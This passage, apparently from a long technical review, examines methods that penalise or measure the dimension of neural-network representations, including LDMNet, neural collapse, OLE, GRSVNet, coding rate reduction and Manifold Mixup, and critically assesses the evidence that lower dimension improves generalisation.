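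Their solution is to split the network f into two parts, h followed by g. They prove that penalising the nuclear norm of f's Jacobian has the same minimum as penalising half the sum of squared gains of h plus half that of g, provided g and h can be any smooth functions and the vector h passes to g can have any dimension. In a linear network, this is the two-layer case of Jacot's formula for the weight decay penalty. One can estimate the squared gains with as few as two extra evaluations per example by adding slight random noise to each part's input and measuring how far its output moves.

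Scarvelis and Solomon tested the method on a problem with a known exact solution, in two and five dimensions, and found it about as accurate as penalising the nuclear norm itself. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the penalty for networks whose Jacobians should have rank one at the training examples. A low-rank Jacobian makes a function respond to few directions near each input, but it does not flatten the representation as a whole. The winding curve, like the circle, has only one direction of movement at each point.

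### LDMNet's formula for dimension

In *LDMNet*, Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2017) try to penalise the dimension of a manifold directly. They pair each input x with the features ξ that the network computes from it, usually in its last hidden layer, and treat the pairs (x, ξ) as points on a collection of manifolds. In their account, a network overfits when these manifolds have too many dimensions.

The penalty rests on an identity from differential geometry. Each coordinate of the surrounding space is a function on the manifold, and its gradient there measures how fast the coordinate changes per unit of distance travelled along the manifold. The squared lengths of these gradients add up to the dimension:

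dim M = |∇α₁|² + |∇α₂|² + … + |∇α_D|²

where αᵢ is the i-th coordinate and D is the number of coordinates. On the unit circle the coordinates are cos t and sin t. Moving along the circle changes them at rates of −sin t and cos t, and sin² t + cos² t = 1, which is the circle's dimension. On a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, the two horizontal coordinates contribute 1 each and the height contributes 0, which gives 2. The identity holds because each gradient is the projection of one coordinate axis onto the manifold's tangent plane, and the squared lengths of these projections always add up to the number of dimensions in the plane.

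Taken literally, however, this penalty is constant. The pairs of photographs and features form a closed curve, as the photographs of the cup do, whatever the network's weights, because the network maps each photograph to one feature vector and similar photographs to similar vectors. More generally, attaching the output of a Lipschitz function to its input does not change the intrinsic dimension. Training can change only how the pairs look at the scale of the distances between sampled points. If the features change very sharply between neighbouring images, a few hundred pairs look like a scattered cloud.

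### What the algorithm minimises

LDMNet's algorithm avoids this difficulty by holding the manifold fixed while it adjusts the coordinates. It alternates between smoothing the features and training the network to match the smoothed versions.

1. Join each training input to its current features, and link each of the resulting points to its 20 nearest neighbours, with weights W that fall with distance.
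2. For each feature, solve the linear system (L + cW)u = cWv, where L is the graph Laplacian of W, v holds the feature's current values and u its smoothed values. A smaller c gives stronger smoothing.
3. Train the network for two passes through the data on the task loss plus a penalty on the squared distance between its features and the smoothed ones.
4. Add any remaining gap between the smoothed and actual features to a running correction, which adjusts v and the network's target in the next round.
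5. Rebuild the neighbour graph and repeat.

Suppose there are two examples, each with a weight of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, c = 1, and a feature has the values 0 and 6. Smoothing changes these values to 2 and 4. The network then learns to move its features toward the smoothed values while still fitting the labels.

While the manifold stays fixed, the sum of squared gradients no longer equals a dimension. For example, halving both coordinates of a circle but measuring their gradients along the original circle lowers the sum from 1 to 1/4, but the smaller circle is still one-dimensional. The algorithm in effect applies the graph-Laplacian penalty to hidden features, using a graph that it builds from both inputs and features and rebuilds during training. This penalty does not measure dimension, but it can make features smoother and more tightly clustered, and so lower their apparent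 dimension at the scale of the sample.

### How strong is the evidence for LDMNet?

Zhu and colleagues compared LDMNet with weight decay and with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. The networks in each comparison were small and had the same structure. The table gives test accuracy for the smallest and largest training sets in the main experiments. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

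| Dataset | Training images per class | Weight decay | Dropout | LDMNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 91.32% | 92.31% | 95.57% |
| MNIST | 6,000 | 99.15% | 99.41% | 99.39% |
| SVHN | 50 | 71.46% | 71.94% | 74.64% |
| SVHN | 700 | 89.69% | 89.83% | 90.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 34.70% | 35.94% | 41.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 700 | 61.84% | 62.59% | 65.59% |

LDMNet's advantage was largest when data were scarce. On MNIST, it cut the error rate from 7.69% to 4.43% with 500 training images (50 per class), but with 60,000 it made two more errors than dropout on 10,000 test images. The best smoothing strength also fell as the training set grew, and was 50 times lower with 60,000 images than with 500.

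LDMNet's largest gain was in face recognition, where the task was to match near-infrared and visible-light photographs of the same people, with about 8,800 training images. Features from a network pretrained on visible-light faces gave 74.51% accuracy after a simple linear reduction. Training two more layers on these features with weight decay or dropout clearly led to overfitting, and accuracy fell to 63.87% and 66.97% respectively. Training the layers with LDMNet instead raised it to 85.02%. Earlier work had reached 80.69% with a low-rank embedding of the same features, so a simpler method had already achieved more than half of the gain over 74.51%.

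These experiments do not establish that lower dimension caused the improvement. For classification, LDMNet can look for an image's neighbours only among training images with the same label. With 50 images per class, 20 neighbours are about 40% of the rest of the class. If a class's images form one connected graph, the smoothing penalty reaches zero only when they all have the same features. The method therefore uses labels to draw each class together, much like penalties that compress each class into its own subspace. On MNIST, the features of test images concentrated near curves and points in two-dimensional plots, but Zhu and colleagues give no numerical estimate of their dimension. They also do not compare LDMNet with a penalty that only pulls features of the same class together. The closest comparison is on the face task, where earlier work obtained 75.96% with a triplet loss, which trains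 images of one person to be closer to each other than to images of other people.

LDMNet's advantage might also shrink against a stronger baseline. Zhu and colleagues wanted to compare regularisers under simple conditions rather than set records, and they used no data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or early stopping, both of which reduce overfitting. They tuned the strength of LDMNet and weight decay but fixed the dropout rate at 0.5. They report each method's best performance and mention a validation set only for the face task.

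Only one experiment used a larger network on all of CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues first trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, with weight decay and dropout, and it reached 87.72% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 88.21% after they fine-tuned it with LDMNet, a gain of 49 correctly classified test images. They don't report a run with the same extra training but without the LDMNet penalty, so the extra training may account for some or all of this gain.

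### Later attempts

Capping the width of a layer is simpler than estimating a dimension, because a layer with eight units cannot have more than eight linear dimensions. Sartipi and Bernal (2023), in *Manifold Regularization for Memory-Efficient Training of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the last part of VGG-16 with progressively narrower layers, down to 8, 16 or 32 units. Their regulariser penalises changes in the distances between examples from one narrow layer to the next, rather than dimension itself. It is meant to limit how much the narrowing distorts the data.

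On CIFAR-10, the regulariser improved accuracy at every width when the network processed only 5, 7 or 9 images per training step. With 8 units and 9 images, accuracy rose from 70.04% to 86.03%. However, training without the regulariser was erratic. The unregularised 8-unit network reached 82.70% with 7 images per step but only 26.10% with 5. The gains may therefore reflect more stable training in an unusual setting, and they are weak evidence about the value of a low dimension.

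Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, penalises linear dimension. He sorts the covariance eigenvalues of each hidden layer from largest to smallest, chooses a target d*, and adds up the variance outside the leading d* directions:

R = λ₍d*+1₎ + λ₍d*+2₎ + … + λ_D

The target problem is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. On one task, the network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, having trained on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs. A fully connected network took an average of 362,100 training steps to generalise without the penalty and 6,900 with it, about 52 times fewer. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, generalised 1.5 to 2 times sooner with the penalty on this task and two similar ones.

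Targets of 8 or fewer dimensions made generalisation slower and less predictable than targets of 16 to 64, and the best average came from 64, half the width of the layer. Kazanskii normally switched the penalty on after 2,000 steps in these networks. When he switched it on after 500 or 1,000 steps, generalisation was slower and more variable. He concludes that removing surplus directions matters more than reaching a particular dimension.

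However, low dimension alone was not enough for the network to generalise. Without the penalty, the participation ratio of the deepest layer halved after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the network took 250,000 to 500,000 steps to generalise. The penalty also falls when all activations shrink, so a change in their size could account for part of the speed-up. Kazanskii had no separate validation set and judged the settings by test performance. This is unlikely to explain a 52-fold difference, but it makes the smaller differences between settings less reliable. He notes that the method's value for language or vision is unknown.

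A regulariser can act on intrinsic dimension as well. *LDReg* (Huang, Campello and colleagues, 2024) uses the same fact about volumes as TwoNN. If the share of points within a distance r of some point grows as r^θ, then θ is the local intrinsic dimension at that point. The paper shows that differences in θ are best measured on a logarithmic scale, so that dimensions of 2 and 4 are much further apart than 20 and 22. Since θ describes only how the count grows with distance, shrinking all activations equally does not change it. This is an advantage over LDMNet's penalty and Kazanskii's, though any estimate of θ from a finite sample can suffer from the errors that affect TwoNN.

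But Huang and colleagues use their regulariser to raise the dimension. They work on self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, for instance by giving similar vectors to two altered versions of one picture. The resulting representations can occupy too few dimensions. They found that this can happen around individual points even when the representations as a whole span many dimensions, and they report that raising the local dimension improved several self-supervised methods. They suggest that the technique could also be used for other kinds of learning.

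Autoencoders can also be used to estimate how many coordinates the data need. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimating Autoencoder (IDEA) Using CancelOut Layer and a Projected Loss* (2025) describes a network that penalises every hidden coordinate in use and compares the reconstruction error with and without the last one. *PCAE* (2026) combines a term that ranks the coordinates by variance with a term that preserves distances. On dSprites, a set of artificial images of simple shapes, the full method found the correct dimension of 4. The estimate rose to 12.8 without the distance term and to 9.8 without the ranking term. The distance term matters because a network that can stretch its coordinates freely can give any of them a large or small variance.

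How far a penalty should lower dimension depends on the task. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that predict several continuous quantities at once, such as the forces to apply at a robot's joints. It used TwoNN to compare the dimension of the last layer's features with that of the correct outputs. Networks generalised poorly when their features had a lower dimension than the outputs. When the features' dimension was equal or higher, reducing it helped only if data were scarce or noisy.

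## What happens when training compresses each class into its own subspace?

LDMNet pulls features of the same class together indirectly, by smoothing them over a graph that links only images with the same label. A loss can also act on the classes directly, drawing the feature vectors of each class into a low-dimensional subspace and pushing the subspaces of different classes apart. A network for ten kinds of object might then use one direction for each kind. Ordinary classifiers already largely learn this arrangement, so an extra loss is useful only if it improves on theirs.

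### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what happens when training continues after a classifier has fitted its training images. They trained three standard kinds of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, using gradient descent and some weight decay but no regularisation term that acts on representations. They saw four changes in the last hidden layer and named them neural collapse.

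1. The feature vectors of each class shrink toward their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the average of all the features, approach equal lengths and equal angles, and spread as far apart as those conditions allow.
3. The final layer's weight vector for each class turns to point the same way as that class's mean.
4. The network's decision becomes the same as picking the class with the nearest mean.

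With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). Three class means form an equilateral triangle, 120° apart as seen from its centre, and ten are about 96° apart. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. If the classes are equally large, the training set collapses to C points in C − 1 dimensions, with intrinsic dimension 0 and a participation ratio of C − 1, which is 9 for CIFAR-10. Uniform shrinking of the activations cannot explain this collapse, because Papyan and colleagues measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) adds that the collapse is gradual and begins before the training error reaches zero.

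The usual training loss for classifiers explains this. The final layer gives each class a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, a lead of 2 for the correct score gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98 and 0.02. The loss therefore keeps falling as the leads grow, even after every training image is on the right side of the boundary.

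A simplified model shows why larger leads accompany collapse. Suppose training could move each feature vector freely, with a penalty proportional to its squared length. For a fixed final layer, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the feature vector, so the loss at the class mean is at most the average loss over the class. Replacing every vector with its class mean also reduces the average squared length, by exactly the variance within the class, so collapsed classes are optimal. The class means spread out for a similar reason, although Garrod and colleagues found that extra layers can favour a lower rank than C − 1. Papyan and colleagues prove that the last two properties in the list follow from the first two if the final layer is the best linear classifier for its features, in either of two standard senses.

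The simplified model applies to any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss, so collapse on the training set is no evidence of generalisation.

Papyan and colleagues nevertheless report that test accuracy improves as collapse proceeds. They compared each network's test accuracy when it first fitted its training set with its test accuracy at the end of training. Accuracy rose in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, including two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, where DenseNet went from 65.04% to 62.38%. The comparison also favours the final measurement, because they chose each network's learning rate (the size of its training steps) by its test error at the end of training.

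*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 that collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images did not collapse on the test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training set went with worse test performance and worse transfer to other tasks. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes neural collapse as often beneficial, and distinguishes it from model collapse, the decline of generative models trained on their own output. The measurements support the weaker claim that collapse usually accompanies small gains in accuracy but does not reliably cause them.

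### Perpendicular classes

Lezama, Qiu and colleagues used a loss that explicitly encourages a similar arrangement. It is based on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which Scarvelis and Solomon penalised in Jacobians. Here the matrix holds the feature vectors of a training batch. If the total squared length of the vectors is fixed, the norm is smallest when they all lie on one line and grows as they spread over more directions.

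The orthogonal low-rank embedding (OLE) loss, which Lezama, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *OLÉ*, add to the cross-entropy loss, is

OLE = Σ_c max(Δ, ‖X_c‖∗) − ‖X‖∗

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, X_c holds the features of class c, and X holds the features of the whole batch. The sum favours few directions within each class, while the subtracted term favours many directions overall. The constant Δ, which they set to 1, removes the reward for shrinking a class once its norm has fallen to that level. Without it, a network could reach zero loss by giving every image the zero vector.

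Suppose two classes have two unit vectors each. If all four vectors lie on one line, each class has a norm of 1.41 and the batch has a norm of 2, so the loss is 2.83 − 2 = 0.83. If the classes lie on perpendicular lines, the batch norm rises to 2.83 and the loss is 0. The loss is also 0 if all four vectors are perpendicular to one another, so that each class spans a plane, because each class norm is then 2 and the batch norm is 4. The OLE loss therefore reaches its minimum only when the classes are perpendicular, but each class can have more than one dimension. In practice, each class was still close to one-dimensional. The features of CIFAR-10's held-out images lay mostly along ten directions, one per class, while ordinary training spread them over many more.

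Perpendicular classes are closely related to neural collapse. If OLE shrinks each of ten classes to a point on its own axis, with all the points equally far from the origin, the vectors from their average to the points have pairwise cosines of exactly −1/9. Ordinary training approaches this same arrangement without OLE. Unlike neural collapse, OLE lets the features of a class vary in length along its axis, and it acts from the start of training.

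Lezama and colleagues report lower error on every network and dataset they tried, with the largest gains where data were scarce. On a face-recognition task with about 91 training images for each of 500 people, error fell from 2.49% to 1.55%. On STL-10, which has 500 labelled images per class, it fell from 28.68% to 25.42%. For a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, it fell from 8.23% to 7.22%.

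With data augmentation and stronger networks, the gains nearly vanish. Adding OLE reduced a DenseNet's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.54% to 5.30%, but the network's designers had reported 5.24% without it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, OLE reduced a 110-layer residual network's error from 23.01% to 22.80%, but the published error without OLE was 22.68%. These gains are no larger than the differences between the two groups' results from ordinary training. Lezama and colleagues tuned the strength of OLE on held-out images and averaged over five runs, but they kept the weight decay fixed, so their results do not show that OLE beats ordinary training with tuned weight decay.

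OLE also made the face network less confident about people who were not in its training data. For photographs of 30 such people, its highest class probability was mostly near 1/500, whereas the ordinary network often gave one of its 500 known people a probability close to 1. On a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, the networks scored 96.57% with OLE and 96.64% without it, so in this case compressing the classes did not noticeably damage the features for unfamiliar faces.

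### Checking the geometry on a second batch

Adding OLE to the cross-entropy loss does not stop a network from memorising random labels. In *Stop memorizing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018) attribute this to the softmax step, which computes class probabilities from the final layer's weights rather than from the subspaces that OLE shapes. A network can therefore lower its cross-entropy without improving the geometry of those subspaces. Researchers also give OLE a small weight so that it doesn't interfere with classification. When the labels are random and the two loss terms conflict, the network can then fit the labels without improving the geometry.

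Their alternative, GRSVNet, derives the class probabilities from the subspaces themselves. Each training step works as follows.

1. Split the batch into two halves, and compute the features of both with the same network.
2. Apply the OLE loss to one half, and find the subspace that each class's features span.
3. Project each feature vector in the other half onto every class's subspace. The length of each projection, divided by the sum of these lengths over all classes, is the predicted probability of that class.
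4. Compute the cross-entropy of these predictions, and add it to the OLE loss with a chosen weight.

Suppose two classes span the horizontal and vertical axes, and the vector (0.8, 0.6) comes from an image of the horizontal class. Its projections have lengths 0.8 and 0.6, so the predicted probability of the correct class is 0.8/1.4, or 57%. Lengthening the vector doesn't change this probability, but it would raise a softmax network's confidence. The probability reaches 100% only when the vector lies on the horizontal axis.

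In a longer version of *Stop memorizing* from 2019, Zhu, Qiu and colleagues trained networks on several datasets with every label replaced at random. Networks with ordinary training, weight decay or OLE reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the training images. GRSVNet stayed near 10% on datasets with ten classes and near 0.5% on one with 200, which is what guessing would achieve. In a smaller test with three classes, a three-layer softmax network fitted shuffled labels perfectly, but GRSVNet remained close to chance even with 100 layers.

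However, a network can memorise random labels and still have zero loss under GRSVNet, for example by sending every image labelled "cat" to one axis and every image labelled "dog" to another. The result therefore depends on which solutions training can find. A softmax network has a fixed target for each class in its final weights, and it can move one image at a time toward that target. In GRSVNet, the target is a subspace computed from about ten other images per class, and these images change at every step. If the labels are random, they provide no consistent direction. Zhu and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a conjecture and leave open whether a much larger network could memorise random labels. They claimed in the 2018 version of the paper that GRSVNet never does so, but in the 2019 version they removed the word "never" and acknowledged that the method still fits some wrong labels,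 especially with large networks on complex data such as CIFAR-10.

With correct labels, GRSVNet usually had the highest test accuracy. The table shows some of the comparisons from the 2019 version.

| Network and training data | Weight decay | Softmax with OLE | GRSVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 83.97% | 84.35% | 87.44% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, learning rate 0.01 | 77.90% | 78.53% | 84.40% |
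| ResNet, CIFAR-10, learning rate 0.1 | 85.38% | 82.60% | 85.16% |
| ResNet, a tenth of CIFAR-10, learning rate 0.1 | 50.39% | 49.31% | 60.50% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 91.53% | 91.67% | 91.65% |
| VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | 45.89% | 46.36% | 47.51% |

Much of GRSVNet's advantage seems to come from a poor learning rate for the baselines. In the two ResNet comparisons on the full dataset, GRSVNet beat weight decay by 6.5 points at a learning rate of 0.01 but was slightly behind at 0.1. Zhu and colleagues used 0.01 for the VGG networks, and they tuned the weights of the geometric terms but not the strength of weight decay.

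For comparison, Papyan and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same dataset without augmentation, trying 25 learning rates for each. Their VGG-13 reached 88.65%, more than GRSVNet's 87.44% with VGG-16, and their ResNet-18 reached 89.44%. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and Papyan and colleagues chose the learning rates that did best on the test set, but GRSVNet's gains on the full CIFAR-10 dataset would probably disappear with careful tuning. The gain on a tenth of the data is more convincing, because it was about ten points at both learning rates.

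GRSVNet also helped when only some labels were wrong. Zhu and colleagues gave random labels to 40% of the training images, trained each network once, discarded the images it had failed to fit, and trained it again on the rest. On SVHN, GRSVNet reached a test accuracy of 85.24%, compared with 68.79% for OLE and 67.70% for weight decay. On CIFAR-10, GRSVNet reached 61.14%, OLE 55.64% and weight decay 54.08%. The procedure disadvantages the baselines, because they fit nearly all the wrong labels in the first round and few images are then discarded. A fairer comparison would stop the baselines' first round early, since networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions.

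### Maximal coding rate reduction

OLE and neural collapse leave little variety within a class. Cats differ in colour and pose, and a representation that gives them all the same direction has lost those differences. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, propose an objective that separates the classes but gives each of them several dimensions. They measure the size of a set of vectors by its coding rate, an estimate of the bits per vector needed to store the set with an error of about ε:

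R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ)

Here Z is a matrix whose columns are the m feature vectors, each with d entries, and I is the identity matrix. In terms of the eigenvalues λᵢ of ZZᵀ/m, the rate is ½ Σ log₂(1 + dλᵢ/ε²). A direction therefore adds almost nothing if the vectors barely extend along it, compared with ε. Training maximises the difference between the rate of the whole set and the average rate of the classes:

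ΔR = R(Z) − Σⱼ (mⱼ/m) R(Zⱼ)

where class j has mⱼ vectors, collected in Zⱼ. Raising ΔR expands the set as a whole and compresses each class. Longer vectors would raise ΔR without any change of shape, so Yu and colleagues fix their scale, for example by giving every vector unit length. This prevents the trivial rescaling that weakens several of the penalties on dimension.

To illustrate the formula in two dimensions, let d = 2 and ε = 1, and take two equally large classes of unit vectors.

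- If both classes lie on the horizontal axis, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 for the whole set and for each class. Every rate is ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits, and ΔR = 0.
- If one class lies on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical axis, the eigenvalues for the whole set are ½ and ½, and its rate is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Each class still has a rate of 0.79, so ΔR is about 0.21 bits.
- If both classes spread evenly over the plane, every rate is 1 bit and ΔR = 0 again.

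The objective thus favours perpendicular classes, as OLE does, but it also depends on how many dimensions each class has. Yu and colleagues prove that if the feature space is large enough and ε small enough, the best arrangement gives each class the highest dimension it is allowed and spreads each class's variance evenly over all its directions except possibly one.

In four dimensions, two classes can occupy perpendicular lines or spread evenly over perpendicular planes, and ε determines which arrangement has the higher ΔR. With ε² = 0.5, the value that Yu and colleagues used in their experiments, ΔR is 0.74 bits for the lines and 0.85 bits for the planes. With ε² = 1, it is slightly higher for the lines, at 0.424 bits against 0.415. The precision ε therefore affects how strongly training compresses each class, and it has no obviously correct value.

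Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with this objective alone, using 128-dimensional features. They assigned each test image to the class with the nearest subspace. Each class's features spanned more than ten dimensions. They then replaced some training labels at random and compared the results with those of a network trained with cross-entropy and the same settings.

| Training labels replaced | Cross-entropy | Coding rate reduction |
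|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.91% | 91.16% |
| 20% | 86.12% | 89.70% |
| 30% | 79.15% | 88.18% |
| 40% | 72.45% | 86.66% |
| 50% | 60.37% | 84.30% |

With few wrong labels, the methods were nearly equal, so the experiment is evidence for robustness to label errors, not for better accuracy in general. The cross-entropy network was trained without early stopping, a loss designed for noisy labels, or any other protection against those errors. Yu and colleagues say they do not know why their method is robust. Its features keep more than ten dimensions per class, so extreme compression cannot be the reason.

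The objective was harder to optimise without labels. In this version, each "class" consists of 50 altered copies of one picture, and the network must keep those copies together and different pictures apart. At first, the full set of features expanded quickly and the objective stalled. Grouping the resulting features recovered CIFAR-10's classes with 57.0% accuracy. Yu and colleagues then rescaled the expansion term so that the features first contracted and then slowly expanded. This raised accuracy to 68.4%, compared with 62.3% for the best earlier method they list. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents coding rate reduction as a measure of a good representation, and the same idea underlies CRATE, a transformer built from coding rates.

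### Manifold Mixup

Compression can also be a side effect of a method whose loss has no term for dimension. *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) trains a network on blends of its own hidden vectors. Each training step chooses a layer at random, runs two images up to that layer, and mixes the two vectors in a random proportion. The remaining layers learn to predict a label mixed in the same proportion. If the blend is 70% of a cat's vector and 30% of a dog's, the correct output is 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". An earlier method, input mixup, blends the images themselves.

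Blending discourages variation within a class because that variation can give the same blended value two different labels. In a hidden layer with a single coordinate, for example, one cat might have the value 0, another cat 2, and a dog 10. An equal blend of the first cat and the dog has the value 5 and the label 50% "cat". A blend of 62.5% of the second cat and 37.5% of the dog also has the value 5, but its label is 62.5% "cat". No function can output both labels for the same value. The conflict disappears if the two cats share one value, or if a second coordinate holds their difference and does not affect the label.

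Verma and colleagues prove this for networks that can compute any function. If the layer has D dimensions and there are C classes, with D at least C − 1, the network can fit all the blended labels exactly with a linear function of the hidden vector. This function needs only C − 1 directions because the label proportions add up to 1. The representations of a class can still vary in the other D − C + 1 directions.

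With ten classes and nine dimensions, each class shrinks to a point, as in neural collapse. In a layer with 512 dimensions, a class can still vary in 503 of them, so the theorem requires very little flattening in a typical wide layer. The formula from Verma and colleagues implies that a class can vary in most directions once the layer has more than about twice as many dimensions as there are classes, although they write that in wider layers most directions will be empty within a class.

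The measurements in the Manifold Mixup paper show some flattening, though less than the paper suggests. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Manifold Mixup reduced the largest singular value of each class's representations from 51.73 to 31.65, and the sum of the others from 78.67 to 40.98. Dropout and weight decay barely reduced that sum. However, most of the change is uniform shrinkage, since the largest singular value's share of the total rose only from 40% to 44%.

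The accuracy gains, however, are well supported. An 18-layer residual network had an error of 4.83% on CIFAR-10 without mixing, 3.82% with input mixup and 2.95% with Manifold Mixup. On CIFAR-100 the errors were 24.01%, 22.11% and 20.34%. These baselines already used weight decay and were far stronger than those for GRSVNet. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison using a 50-layer network, Verma and colleagues tuned each method on a validation set. The error was 4.96% with no added regulariser, 5.09% with dropout, 4.77% with cutout (which hides part of each image), 4.25% with input mixup and 3.77% with Manifold Mixup. Of the methods in this section, Manifold Mixup therefore has the best evidence of a gain over tuned alternatives. Too much mixing can reduce accuracy, however. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 55.52% to 58.70% with mild mixing but fell to 48.14% with the strongest mixing.

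It is doubtful whether flattening causes the gain. Verma and colleagues tried mixing at different depths of the 18-layer network, numbered from 0 at the input.

| Layers available for mixing | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.27% | 76.40% |
| 0 | 96.73% | 78.15% |
| 1 | 96.10% | 78.72% |
| 2 | 95.19% | 76.50% |
| 2 and 3 | 95.32% | 76.46% |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 97.23% | 79.60% |

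The theorem assumes that the layers before the mixing point can produce any representation, which is most plausible deep in the network. But mixing only in the deeper layers gave almost no benefit, and mixing at the input or in the first of these hidden layers gave most of the benefit. A simpler explanation is that mixing early in the network acts as data augmentation, giving the later layers many new examples to learn from. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the dimension of each class's representations in these same networks and checking whether accuracy rises as that dimension falls.

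## Do networks with lower-dimensional activations generalise better?

Researchers can also study dimension without trying to change it. They measure the dimension of the activations in normally trained networks, usually with the TwoNN estimator, and check whether the networks with lower dimension do better on new data.

### Estimates rise in early layers and fall in late ones

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, examined 14 ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five ResNets. They took 500 images from each of the seven largest classes and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class's activations separately at each layer. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 in the first 20–40% of the layers and then fell toward the output. They call this shape a hunchback.

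In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in two smaller networks. One classified the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST with 90.96% test accuracy, and the other was a residual network with 87.6% on CIFAR-10. Estimates from TwoNN and from a second estimator that works at a coarser scale both rose and then fell.

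Training produces the hunchback. In an untrained VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues found that the TwoNN estimate was nearly flat across the layers. Training raised it in the middle of the network and lowered it to about 18 in the last hidden layer. By contrast, the number of linear directions needed to explain 90% of the variance changed across the layers in a similar way in trained and untrained networks. After training, it was about 200 in the last hidden layer.

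Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the activations lie on curved manifolds. They generated a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as VGG-16's last hidden layer, and TwoNN estimated a far higher dimension for the cloud than for the activations. The estimate for this layer therefore reflects more than the spread of variance over linear directions, which is what Schulte and Rügamer take such estimates to reflect. Curvature would explain the difference, but so would tight clusters of images, with each cluster varying in only a few directions.

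The early rise in measured dimension cannot come from new degrees of freedom, but a layer can make existing ones easier to detect. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that stretching one coordinate enough makes a sample look one-dimensional. If a network undoes the stretch, the other coordinates become detectable again.

Ansuini and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST by adding a random brightness to each image, with the same amount added to every pixel. This gave the images one more way to vary, yet their estimated dimension fell from about 13 to about 3. In a small network, the estimated dimension rose across the early layers after training on the altered digits, but not after training on the originals. The network trained on the altered digits still classified about 98% of test images correctly. An early rise can therefore come from removing a large variation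 unrelated to the label.

When Ansuini and colleagues shuffled the labels, the small network still fitted all its training images, but the TwoNN estimate of dimension grew in the second half of the network instead of falling. This is compatible with the argument that memorised classes can also collapse toward points. TwoNN uses only ratios of distances, so a class can shrink evenly to a tiny cluster without changing its estimated dimension.

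### Lower dimension went with lower error on ImageNet

To compare the 14 networks more precisely, Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer from about 2,000 training images of all classes. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. They had a correlation of 0.94 with top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses. Among the five ResNets alone, the correlation was 0.99. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) reports the same tendency in small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

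These correlations are strikingly high, but the networks differ in many ways besides dimension. The ResNets are newer and mostly deeper than AlexNet, and the width of the last hidden layer varies from 512 to 4,096. The comparison also does not hold training accuracy constant. A network that separates its training classes better could have both a lower estimated dimension on training images and a lower test error, without one causing the other.

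Recanatesi and colleagues, who are sometimes cited for the same link between low dimension and better generalisation, argue for it from the number of samples needed to cover a space. They did not measure a correlation between dimension and test accuracy. When they doubled the number of units in each layer of their Fashion-MNIST network, accuracy rose by 2.1% but the dimension estimates barely changed.

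Dimension can also rise during training without substantial overfitting. Ansuini and colleagues found this in the last hidden layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, where dimension fell and then slowly rose again. In language models, dimension and performance may even be positively correlated. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which higher dimension went with better validation performance during fine-tuning.

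### Varying weight decay and dropout

Brown and colleagues removed several of these differences by training the same network, a ResNet-18, many times. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they tried 25 strengths of weight decay, from 0.000001 to 0.08, and separately 16 dropout rates, from 5% to 80%. They trained every network for 200 passes through the data, with random crops, flips and rotations. They report perfect training accuracy throughout, so differences in validation accuracy reflect generalisation, not how well the networks fitted the training images.

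They applied TwoNN to the activations of validation images and recorded both the dimension of the last layer before the classifier and the highest estimate in any layer. This peak always came after the first residual block.

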